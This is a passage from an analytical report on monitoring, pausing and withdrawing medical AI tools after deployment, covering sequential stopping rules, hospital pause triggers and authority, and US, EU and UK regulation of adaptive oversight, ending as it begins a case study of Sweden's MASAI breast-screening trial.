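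Ciolino and colleagues recommend that stopping boundaries should guide the committee without binding it, since it may have information beyond the main result, such as the findings of a related trial. Writing them down in advance is still useful because the committee then has to explain any departure. Pocock reports a 1970s survey in which 22 of 38 cancer trials had no stopping rule. Under the current reporting guideline for randomised trials, researchers should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*).

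### A stopping rule for a single system

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test suits the many roll-outs that have only a count of errors and no control group. Manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

Suppose again that a radiology department accepts a 2% error rate from its image reader and wants to detect a rate of 4%. It uses the same log-likelihood ratios as the cumulative sum chart, adding 0.693 for each error and subtracting 0.0206 for each correct result. Unlike the chart's sum, this one can fall below zero, so the test can clear a system as well as stop it.

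The department chooses a false-alarm rate α of 5%, the chance of stopping a system whose true error rate is 2%, and a miss rate β of 10%, the chance of clearing one whose true rate is 4%. Wald's boundaries are then approximately

stop: ln((1 − β)/α) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89

accept the lower rate: ln(β/(1 − α)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

The upper boundary is reached when the results are 18 times as likely under an error rate of 4% as under 2%. Five errors in the first 30 cases would stop the roll-out, because 5 × 0.693 − 25 × 0.0206 = 2.95. If there are no errors, the system is cleared after 110 cases, since 2.25/0.0206 is about 109. Each error delays clearance by about 34 cases.

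When the true rate is either 2% or 4%, the test needs somewhat more than 300 cases on average. A single analysis at the end, with the same error rates, would need about 580. However, nobody knows beforehand when the test will end, and the article on trial sequential analysis suggests that this is why clinical trials have rarely adopted it. The test takes longest when the true rate is between 2% and 4%. At 2.9%, it would need about 500 cases on average and sometimes far more, so the department should also set a maximum number of cases.

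Clearing a system after 110 cases without an error gives less assurance than it seems to, because by the 3/n rule its true error rate could still be 2.7%.

The thresholds depend on which mistake the department considers worse. If it tolerated a false-alarm rate of 20%, three errors in the first 30 cases would stop the roll-out. If it wanted a miss rate of 1%, it would need 221 clean cases instead of 110. For software whose errors can kill, false alarms are usually the less serious mistake, provided the department can manage without the software for a while.

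The rule can also react too slowly. If the image reader got its first four cases wrong, the sum would be 2.77, which is too low to stop the test. A sensible radiologist would stop by then, because four errors in a row suggest a technical fault, like the wrong file format that made the Toronto kidney model useless. The test instead assumes that errors occur independently. It also gives a missed bleed the same weight as a harmless false mark. A statistical rule therefore cannot be the only way to halt a deployment.

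### What would happen without the system?

Halting a useful system harms patients too. Suppose radiologists using image-reading software miss 4% of brain bleeds. If they would miss 3% without it, switching it off prevents ten misses per 1,000 bleeds, but if they would miss 6%, switching it off causes twenty more. The accepted error rate should therefore be based on the error rate without the software, not on what the vendor promised.

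That comparison is difficult because care without the software may have changed since the department introduced it. Ciolino and colleagues warn of the same problem in drug trials that judge safety against historical rates, and they consider a comparison group treated at the same time more useful. A radiology department may have missed 3% of bleeds two years ago, when a second radiologist read every difficult scan. If it has since dropped the second reading, it might miss 6% without the software next week and return to 3% only after hiring another radiologist. If it misses between 3% and 6% with the software, stopping now would lead to more deaths until the new radiologist starts, and the department might do better to hire first.

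It also has options short of a full halt. It can restore the previous version, exclude the patients for whom the errors occur, or return to silent running, which protects patients while still producing evidence about the fault. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes autonomy as "a dial, not a switch". That advice was about granting AI more autonomy, but it applies equally to reducing it.

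### Pausing for a surprise

A boundary covers only the harms that someone chose to count. Nolan (2025) reported that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening although he did not have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, had produced a summary that listed diabetes, suspected heart disease and a hospital address that did not exist. Health service officials called the mistake a one-off human error. A clinic that counted only the diagnoses missing from its summaries would not have recorded this error.

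Such errors seem to be fairly common. In an ECRI survey of 124 leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance, nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected care (AuntMinnie, *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*).

A hospital can name some triggers for a pause in advance, even for failures it cannot predict. It should pause after a death or serious injury in which the AI's output may have played a part, or after a dangerous error of a kind that nobody had listed. It should also pause if the maker has changed the software without notice, or if the logs are missing and staff cannot trace which patients an error affected. Penn State's *Treatment Effects Monitoring; Safety Monitoring* includes fraud and misconduct among the reasons for ending a trial,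 and falsified monitoring data would be an equally good reason to suspend an AI system.

None of these triggers proves that the system does more harm than good, so the pause should be short. The hospital might allow three days, after which a named person has to resume, restrict or end use of the system. Without a deadline, a pause can turn into a withdrawal that nobody decided on, and staff who expect that will hesitate to pause the system.

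### Who has the authority?

Clinicians are usually the first to see that something is wrong. A few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, an AI sepsis alert led to an instruction to give a patient intravenous fluids. The nurse objected because the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not clear the fluid. A physician then ordered a different treatment, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026). Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* cites the case as an example of providers pressuring staff to follow AI alerts. Such pressure may make it hard for staff to overrule an alert even when they have the formal right to do so.

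Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can halt them with a "stop button or a similar procedure", as RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026) quotes it. In September, *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reported that US hospital technology leaders now design the off switch before launch. But a stop button is little help at three in the morning if the nurse in charge needs a director's permission to press it. A sensible rule would let any senior clinician on duty pause a system on her own ward, and would leave the decision about the whole hospital to a committee.

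The committee can weigh evidence from all wards, but its members may include the people who chose the system. At UW Health, Liao and colleagues distinguish retiring a model that is no longer needed from removing one because of errors or poor performance. Both models they retired were no longer needed. Their committees also kept one model from launching because it performed badly in testing. They report no removals for poor performance after launch. Perhaps none was necessary, but rejecting a model is also much easier before anyone's reputation depends on it.

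The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a lawsuit in which a former leader at Mayo Clinic claims that someone pushed a hospital AI tool through despite its safeguards, although its error rate was 67%. If the claims are true, they show how serious such a conflict could be, but a court would have to establish what the figure measures and who made the decision. Drug trials reduce this risk by putting outsiders on the monitoring committee. Hospitals could do the same, and several small ones could share a committee.

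The vendor can stop a faulty version everywhere at once, which no hospital can, but it loses revenue and perhaps customers if it does. A regulator has no such stake and can act against an unwilling vendor, but it learns of problems late and mostly through incident reports. After a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary added AI to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, the number of unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and injuries rose from eight to at least 100, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Artificial intelligence in medicine has harmed dozens of patients*. This count alone is not enough to determine whether the AI was at fault.

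Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* cites a review in which AI devices were recalled at about twice the rate of all devices authorised under similar FDA rules. A recall can mean correcting a device rather than removing it, so many of these devices may have stayed in use. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up after losing key staff.

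### Documented pauses and withdrawals

The best documented case from late 2026 is Monument Health's block on OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked the platform when it found out that a doctor had put data from over 100 patients' records into it. The health system's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections to the block, according to *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 6 November 2026).

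Monument's decision was about privacy, and there was little evidence on which to base a decision about patients' health. ICT&health describes a study of 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians had sent to OpenEvidence by June 2026. The study did not establish whether the answers were accurate or whether patients did better, so nobody could say how much care was lost through the block.

Concern about data also led to the widest block. On 26 June 2026, *Israel blocks public AI tools on government hospital computers* (Hadar, 2026) reported that Israel's Health Ministry had blocked the tools because of cyber risks and possible leaks of patient information. Three days later, physicians and AI experts said that staff had moved to their own devices (Hadar, 2026, *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*). If so, the ministry had lost most of its ability to see what staff were doing with AI. Unapproved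 use is a real danger. In October, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an AI tool without approval (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). A hospital that blocks a popular tool should therefore offer staff an approved alternative at the same time.

Other withdrawals followed disappointing results. Nebraska Medicine ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry because accuracy levelled off near 80% (Bruce, 2026, *The pilot we killed*, 21 October). Health systems also dropped tools that patients ignored or that new Epic features had made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall-prevention cameras at Renown (Bruce, 2026, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, 24 November).

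The reasons given in these cases are privacy, accuracy and lack of use, not measured harm to patients. News reports are a poor sample, since hospitals have little reason to publicise a system that hurt someone, but the pattern fits what hospitals can easily observe. A data leak is a single identifiable event, whereas detecting a rise in missed diagnoses takes hundreds of confirmed cases.

### Getting back to the old practice

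Most of these tools were also easy to remove, because they were websites, pilots or additions that few people used. The control dilemma becomes a practical problem when a system is built into the patient record and a ward's work depends on it.

Hospitals can integrate an AI tool quickly and at no charge. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that the company was offering hospitals free deployment across their whole systems. Integration may stop doctors from copying patient data into an outside website, but it also makes the tool part of their daily routine. A free product may also avoid the review that a large purchase would get. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is moving more slowly. It has held back 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health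 holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

Contracts can make it expensive for a hospital to leave a vendor. Before signing, when it has the most bargaining power, a hospital should insist on the right to suspend the system without penalty, return to an earlier version, and keep the logs if it leaves.

Lost staff and skills are harder to recover than money. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that a leader at Banner Health warned in September that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. This is one person's concern, and the colonoscopy studies support it only weakly. Job cuts have a more certain effect. The Next Web reports that a dozen nurses say Montefiore hospital in New York laid them off and replaced them with AI software. One had read patient charts there for 39 years. If the software fails, the hospital may need months to hire and train people for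 the work.

Team8's *Healthcare Cyber Resilience* (2026) argues that health care has long assumed staff can go back to manual work when systems fail, and that this assumption becomes less true every year. Team8 invests in cybersecurity companies, so it stands to gain from this warning, but its comparison with other industries is still useful. Visa holds regular "disaster days" on which it breaks its own systems to test how well they recover, and Netflix randomly disables servers in use.

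A hospital could do something similar with its sepsis score by hiding the alerts on one ward for a day and seeing whether nurses still know the older checks, have time for them and notice the sickest patients. Because this could harm someone, a doctor outside the ward should watch the hidden alerts and step in when a patient is in danger. Repeating the drill on different wards would also give the hospital a rough, current picture of care without the score, which it needs to set its halting rule. If a ward cannot cope for a day without the alerts, the hospital should rebuild the old routine there before introducing the score anywhere else.

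## Do current regulations allow oversight to adapt as evidence comes in?

A hospital can switch off a sepsis score on its own wards, but only a regulator can restrict the score everywhere or compel the vendor to produce missing evidence. Device regulators traditionally make their main decision before a product goes on sale, when they know least about its effects in use. Adaptive governance is oversight designed to change its requirements as evidence comes in. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for this approach in US health, safety and environmental rules and found it rare. One exception is air pollution law, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards against new research every five years.

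For medical AI, adaptive governance would need four parts. Permission would be provisional and limited to certain hospitals, certain patients or a set period. The maker would have to gather specified evidence. The review date would be public from the start, and the regulator would have the power to tighten the terms or withdraw permission.

A regulator might, for example, let a vendor install its ranking software in twenty emergency departments for 18 months, on condition that it reports how long the sickest patients wait. If permission lapses without the report, the vendor has to produce the evidence to keep selling, but if permission continues until the regulator proves harm, the vendor gains by not looking for any.

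### Thirty years of provisional drug approval

In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA began to approve some drugs for serious diseases on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A company that receives this accelerated approval must run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails or the company does not carry it out, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

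Many of these trials ran late. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in one case by nearly 12 years. Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

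Completed trials did not always establish whether a drug benefited patients, either. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals for more than five years each. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn and seven were still open. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, so the FDA must have converted at least nine without such proof.

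Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow a withdrawal can be. The FDA approved it in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of 1,708 women found that 11.0% of those who took it gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The maker contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on the market until April 2023.

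The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, is stricter by default because it expires after a year unless the company renews it. Thirty drugs received one in the first ten years, up to 2016. Eleven moved to a standard authorisation after an average of four years, 17 remained conditional, and companies withdrew two for commercial reasons. Regulators revoked none. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, kept its conditional authorisation from 2014 until March 2025. The European regulator's scientific committee had recommended against renewal in 2023, but the European Commission asked the committee to reconsider. An authorisation with an expiry date can therefore continue despite a recommendation against renewal when patients have no good alternative.

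Accuracy on stored scans is a surrogate endpoint for AI, much as tumour shrinkage is for cancer drugs. It is easy to measure and plausibly linked to benefit, but the link can fail, as it did when chatbots that gave good answers on their own did not help the people who consulted them as expected. The programme for approving drugs on surrogate endpoints has performed poorly in several respects, but it does require another trial of each drug. The FDA usually requires no further trial of an AI device that it clears on accuracy, and the clearance has no expiry date.

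Evidence on AI could also arrive faster than evidence on cancer drugs. Cancer researchers may have to wait years to see whether patients live longer, while deaths from sepsis mostly occur within weeks, so an AI vendor with no results after three years would have a much weaker excuse than a cancer drug company.

### United States: planned changes to the product

An AI maker in the United States normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Raz, Inbar and Avnoon (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, argue that makers almost always avoid retraining a system after launch because of the cost of reassessment. Many systems that could learn from new patients therefore stay unchanged, and doctors learn by experience where the software is oversensitive and when to ignore it. The article is a perspective piece that draws on fieldwork in hospitals,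 and it does not count how many makers avoid retraining.

In December 2022, Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA clears this plan together with the device, and the maker may then carry out the changes in it without a new application. According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three components:

- a description of the modifications, specific enough for the maker to test each one
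- a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and the way updates reach users
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together

The maker of software that detects brain bleeds on scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from new machines. The protocol could require every version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed test set, and require the maker to notify hospitals before an update. If a version missed that threshold, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker also could not use the plan to turn the software into a brain tumour detector, because that would change its intended use.

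If the protocol compares each version only with the one before, the reader can get worse with every update and still meet the rule. Suppose the maker may release any version that finds at most one percentage point fewer bleeds than the last. A reader that starts by finding 95% of bleeds could fall to 89% after six updates in three years. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) call this decline "bio-creep". A maker can prevent most of it by comparing each version with the original or with the best so far.

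Change control plans solve a narrower problem than adaptive governance is meant to solve. They let a maker change its product within limits agreed with the FDA at the start, but they set no date for the agency to reassess whether the device helps patients. A maker that never wants to change its product does not need a plan.

Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market. The power covers only certain devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences, and a study normally lasts no more than three years. Coleman and Pencina report that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly.

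In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources people rely on, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' behaviour affects the results, but the request created no duties. In January 2025, the agency had published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that this guidance was still not final when the agency set its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency aims to finish it and draft separate guidance on generative AI within 12 months. Even final guidance only describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind manufacturers.

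### TEMPO: use first, authorisation later

The closest American equivalent to provisional permission is a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). It is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and rewards measurable improvements in patients with chronic conditions. Under TEMPO, the FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while a maker offers its device to ACCESS patients and collects data.

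The pilot limits the risk to patients. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, devices must not have the potential for serious risk, and patients use them alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. Eligible conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain and depression. The agency expects to admit about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It may ask applicants for safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, performance goals, a statistical plan and interim reports, for example every six months.

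The FDA named Dexcom the first participant in its TEMPO pilot on 22 July 2026. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program combines glucose readings with "AI insights" and tailored guidance. It is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and may help people with prediabetes lower their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for these purposes.

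Whether it will find out depends on the quality of the data. The FDA's list of useful information for applicants includes performance goals but not a comparison group. Without one, a programme that does nothing can appear to work. People often enter such programmes after an unusually high reading, and their next reading tends to be closer to the average. The expected second reading is

population average + r × (first reading − population average),

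where r is the correlation between repeated readings. If the population average is 5.6%, r is 0.8 and participants enter with an average HbA1c of 6.1%, their next reading will average 5.6 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 6.0%. A similar group outside the programme would show the same fall of 0.1 points, and the maker could subtract it.

TEMPO may also reduce formal protections for patients, because the requirements that the FDA may choose not to enforce include its own rules on informed consent and ethics review. The pilot is more deliberate than an ordinary purchase because it includes a plan for the data, but its participants could have fewer rights than people in a conventional study of the same device.

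Under the TEMPO pilot, the FDA expects makers to apply for ordinary authorisation eventually, and it negotiates a timetable with each one instead of setting a common expiry date. It has only promised not to enforce the law, so it can resume enforcement. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, objected at the launch that the FDA had given little concrete detail about the benefits of taking part. It compared the pilot with PreCert, an earlier experiment in which the FDA tried assessing software companies instead of individual products. The FDA concluded in 2022 that this would require new legislation. TEMPO could likewise produce useful lessons without changing the rules for anyone outside it. Other public bodies also run trials, including Utah's prescription pilot and Medicare's WISeR programme.

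### European Union: strong surveillance, postponed AI rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already contains much of what adaptive governance requires. Every manufacturer must have a system for collecting data on its device throughout the device's life, and must use the data to update its assessment of benefits and risks. Most diagnostic software falls into class IIa or above. Manufacturers of class IIa devices must update a safety report at least every two years, and those of riskier devices at least every year. All manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or ten if a patient died, as well as any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents.

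Notified bodies, the mostly private organisations that assess devices before sale, issue certificates for at most five years. They audit makers every year and can suspend or withdraw a certificate. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews scaled to risk. This would save makers money on well-understood products, but products whose effects are still uncertain should keep a fixed date because it is most useful for them.

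The regulation has little room for provisional permission. Raz and colleagues discuss ChestLink, which in 2022 became the first fully autonomous medical AI to receive European certification. It may report on a chest X-ray by itself only when the patient is healthy. They argue that letting it learn from all cases under clinicians' supervision could have shown what is lost by restricting it this way. Staged permission would allow this kind of test, and the maker would have to justify each extension with results.

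The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems. These include AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by a notified body. Makers must monitor performance throughout the system's life, but may combine this with the surveillance they already do under device law. Hospitals must also monitor a high-risk system in use, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Like US law, the Act lets makers plan certain changes in advance so that a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for each of those changes.

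None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, delays of 16 and 12 months. Lawmakers delayed the duties so that companies would have technical standards and guidance first. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns companies' readiness rather than new evidence about harm to patients.

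The delay may also have lasting effects, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless the maker significantly changes their design. A vendor that sells its software before the deadline and makes no significant design changes can avoid the duties for years. This gives it a reason to leave an ageing model unimproved, which change control plans are supposed to discourage.

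How directly the Act will apply to medical devices was disputed. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to move device law to a different part of the Act's annex, according to the Portuguese institute IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). For laws in that part, the Act's requirements apply to products mainly through later changes to the sector's own rules. The adopted regulation amends the AI Act and the laws on aviation and machinery, as its full title in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shows, but it does not amend the Medical Device Regulation. It also addresses possible overlaps between the AI Act and sector laws, including the one on devices, an issue that Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The exact duties that device makers will face in 2028 may still change.

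The Act also requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which a maker tests a product under an authority's supervision. The maker remains liable if the product injures a patient, but the authority will not fine the maker for breaching the Act as long as it follows the agreed plan in good faith. As adopted in 2024, the Act's separate rules for real-world tests outside a sandbox covered only standalone high-risk systems. Tests of medical devices on patients remained under the existing law on clinical investigations. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of standalone high-risk uses, so a vendor whose triage software also counts as a medical device would have to work out which rules govern its test.

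### United Kingdom: a learner's licence for AI

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, in which makers, regulators and health care organisations use real products to study difficult regulatory questions. Taking part does not give makers permission to sell their products. The third phase, which opened for applications in October 2026, focuses on monitoring devices after deployment. It has three years of additional government funding, and the MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November.

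The most ambitious proposals for adaptive governance in the three systems come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA set up in September 2025. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules are sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call are rarely satisfied with the status quo, so the figure is of little use for judging general opinion.

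The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes its proposal for staged authorisations, modelled on the L-plates used by learner drivers in Britain. A new AI model would enter the health service under close supervision and narrow limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once it was shown to be safe and to work well. The Commission also called for monitoring throughout a device's life, a public source of safety information on individual devices, and stronger enforcement powers, which would include fines according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

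Under the staged scheme, the first hospitals would have to show they are ready for AI. This protects early patients, but the regulator should treat the move to ordinary hospitals as another stage with its own conditions.

On 6 October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations. However, MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) commits the government only to "exploring" staged authorisation, and the timetable for the recommendations is due by spring 2027. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026. For now, makers in Great Britain must monitor their products and report serious incidents, under rules that became more detailed in June 2025, but they cannot apply for staged authorisation.

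| Arrangement | Provisional permission | Duty to gather evidence | Date for review | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval of drugs | Yes | Confirmatory trial | Trial deadline, without automatic expiry | Yes, but often slow |
| US change control plan | No | Tests of each planned change | None | Only the FDA's general powers |
| US TEMPO pilot | Yes, for a few lower-risk devices | Data from use and interim reports | Timetable agreed with each maker | FDA can resume enforcement |
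| EU Medical Device Regulation | No | Surveillance throughout the device's life | Certificate lasts at most five years | Yes |
| UK staged authorisation (under consideration) | Yes | Evidence from supervised use | Not yet set | Stronger powers recommended |

### If the evidence never arrives

Critics of provisional permission can point to the drug figures. A company that is already selling its product has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales, and patients may refuse to join a trial if they can get the treatment without one. After several years, withdrawing the product seems cruel or impractical, so the provisional permission becomes permanent in practice.

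Congress responded to this problem in December 2022, in the same law that created change control plans for devices. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on progress every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. These powers are too new to show how well they work, but they address the right weakness, since regulators have the most influence over a company before it starts selling.

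An AI regulator could go further and limit the number of hospitals until the results are in. Suppose that 20% of sepsis patients die and a vendor expects its score to reduce this to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

patients in each group. Twenty hospitals with 600 sepsis patients a year would supply all 12,000 within a year. A trial that randomised whole hospitals would need more, perhaps two or three times as many, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Even so, a regulator could get an answer from a few dozen hospitals. The first Epic sepsis model reached hundreds before a large independent study appeared.

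A cap also reduces lock-in. If the result is bad, thirty hospitals rather than five hundred have to return to their older practice, and fewer people with a stake in the product will resist. But patients elsewhere wait longer for a score that may save lives. In the example, a cap that kept a working score from 10,000 sepsis patients would lead to about 200 avoidable deaths. The regulator does not know in advance whether the score works, so it has to weigh that loss against the harm a bad score could do in the same hospitals.

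Automatic expiry would be unsafe if a hospital whose nurses rely on ranking software lost it overnight because the vendor filed a report late. The regulator could stop new sales on the expiry date and give existing users a few months to restore their earlier routine. It should also be able to grant a short extension if the evidence is late for a good reason, but it should publish that reason, because a temporary permission can become permanent unnoticed when extensions are private.

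### Who can afford the monitoring?

Another objection is that heavy monitoring protects large companies from competition. Suppose a proper monitoring programme costs a vendor $300,000 a year. A company with 500 hospital customers can recover this by charging each $600, whereas a start-up with five would have to charge each $60,000. Small hospitals face the same problem.

Coleman and Pencina argue for targeted surveillance partly because they think badly designed rules can hurt patients too, by delaying useful devices or by raising costs where variable outputs do no harm. They oppose an expensive new round of tests before sale that would duplicate the FDA's review, and they want oversight to focus on what devices do after deployment. Their paper states the position of the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours market-based health policy, although Pencina is also Duke Health's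 chief data scientist.

The proposed monitoring method depends on the source of the problem. The maker's original tests would be repeated on devices whose outputs may shift because they keep analysing new data. If variation is built into the model itself, as when the same scan can produce different answers, hospitals would collect data on errors, safety events and signs of decline from routine care. Much of this data, including malfunctions that have not yet injured anyone, could come from the electronic patient record. The FDA would set general goals, and groups of hospitals, makers and technology companies would run the system day to day.

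Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join because a failure could damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. In US law, a maker can sometimes escape liability if it has properly warned the doctor who chose the product. Coleman and Pencina believe this defence would not apply to complex AI whose risks a doctor cannot fully assess. If they are right, makers have a strong reason to prevent harm. But fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from collecting records that would show what it knew.

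The greatest weakness of a voluntary registry is that the makers of poor products have the least reason to join. Hospitals could refuse to buy high-risk AI from vendors that stay out, though small hospitals may not have enough bargaining power. A better compromise would keep Paragon's narrow scope and shared infrastructure but make participation compulsory for devices that could seriously harm patients. The regulator could scale the fee to a vendor's sales, so that a start-up with five customers would pay less than its largest rival.

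The British Commission takes a similar view of shared work but relies more on public bodies. It wants contracts between makers and health care providers to state who controls which risk, so that front-line staff do not have to do all the work after deployment. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which supplied research for the Commission, said the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. Her warning is fair, because a hospital can have a legal duty to monitor AI without having the staff to do it.

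### Software outside the rules

Adaptive rules for devices do not cover software that the law does not treat as a device. US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to check the basis of its recommendations instead of relying on them. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on such software is more lenient than its 2022 guidance. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because a program offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions usually remains a device, because a doctor may not have time to check its reasoning.

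The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Doctors have always consulted textbooks and guidelines without the FDA's permission, and an agency that reviewed every reference program would have less time for dangerous ones. But this argument depends on doctors checking the software's advice, even when they are busy.

In Britain, the MHRA has confirmed that some AI scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The Commission also found that makers self-declare many AI products as Class I, the lowest risk class, so regulators know little about their benefits and risks. It thinks some of these products need more scrutiny before use. In several countries, public chatbots can fall outside device rules if their makers do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment, even when millions of people use them for those purposes.

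Congress allowed the FDA to bring exempt decision-support software under device law if the agency finds that using it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency needs evidence of harm to make that finding, but makers of exempt software have no duty under device law to collect or report any. The software could therefore cause serious harm for a long time before the FDA had grounds to act.

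A modest duty would break this circle without subjecting every program to full review. Once a product reached a certain number of patients or clinicians, its maker would have to register it, report serious incidents and give independent researchers enough access to test it. The number of users is a crude measure of risk, but it is easy to verify and hard for a maker to avoid by describing the product differently. Even a threshold of 95,000 clinicians, a tenth of OpenEvidence's reach in June 2026, would exempt small developers.

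## What has happened when medical AI was rolled out in stages, and when it was not?

Between 2021 and 2026, organisations introduced medical AI in different ways. Swedish researchers enrolled more than 100,000 women in a randomised trial with a halting rule. A chain of Kenyan clinics tested one tool several times, and Utah let a company automate prescription renewals in phases. The US Medicare programme started AI-assisted approvals in six states on the same day, and OpenAI offered the public a health chatbot. These cases can be compared by what the organisers introduced in stages, what they measured, when they would have stopped, what surprised them and what they changed.

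### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Breast radiologists are scarce, so a team led from Lund University tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. Its MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

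A computer randomly assigned each examination to standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored every examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images, but a radiologist always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the existing screening programme found about five cancers per 1,000 women. Once 80,000 women had taken part in the trial, the researchers could halt it if the rate in the AI group was as low as three per 1,000. They found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, so they continued. Radiologists in the AI group had done 44% fewer readings.

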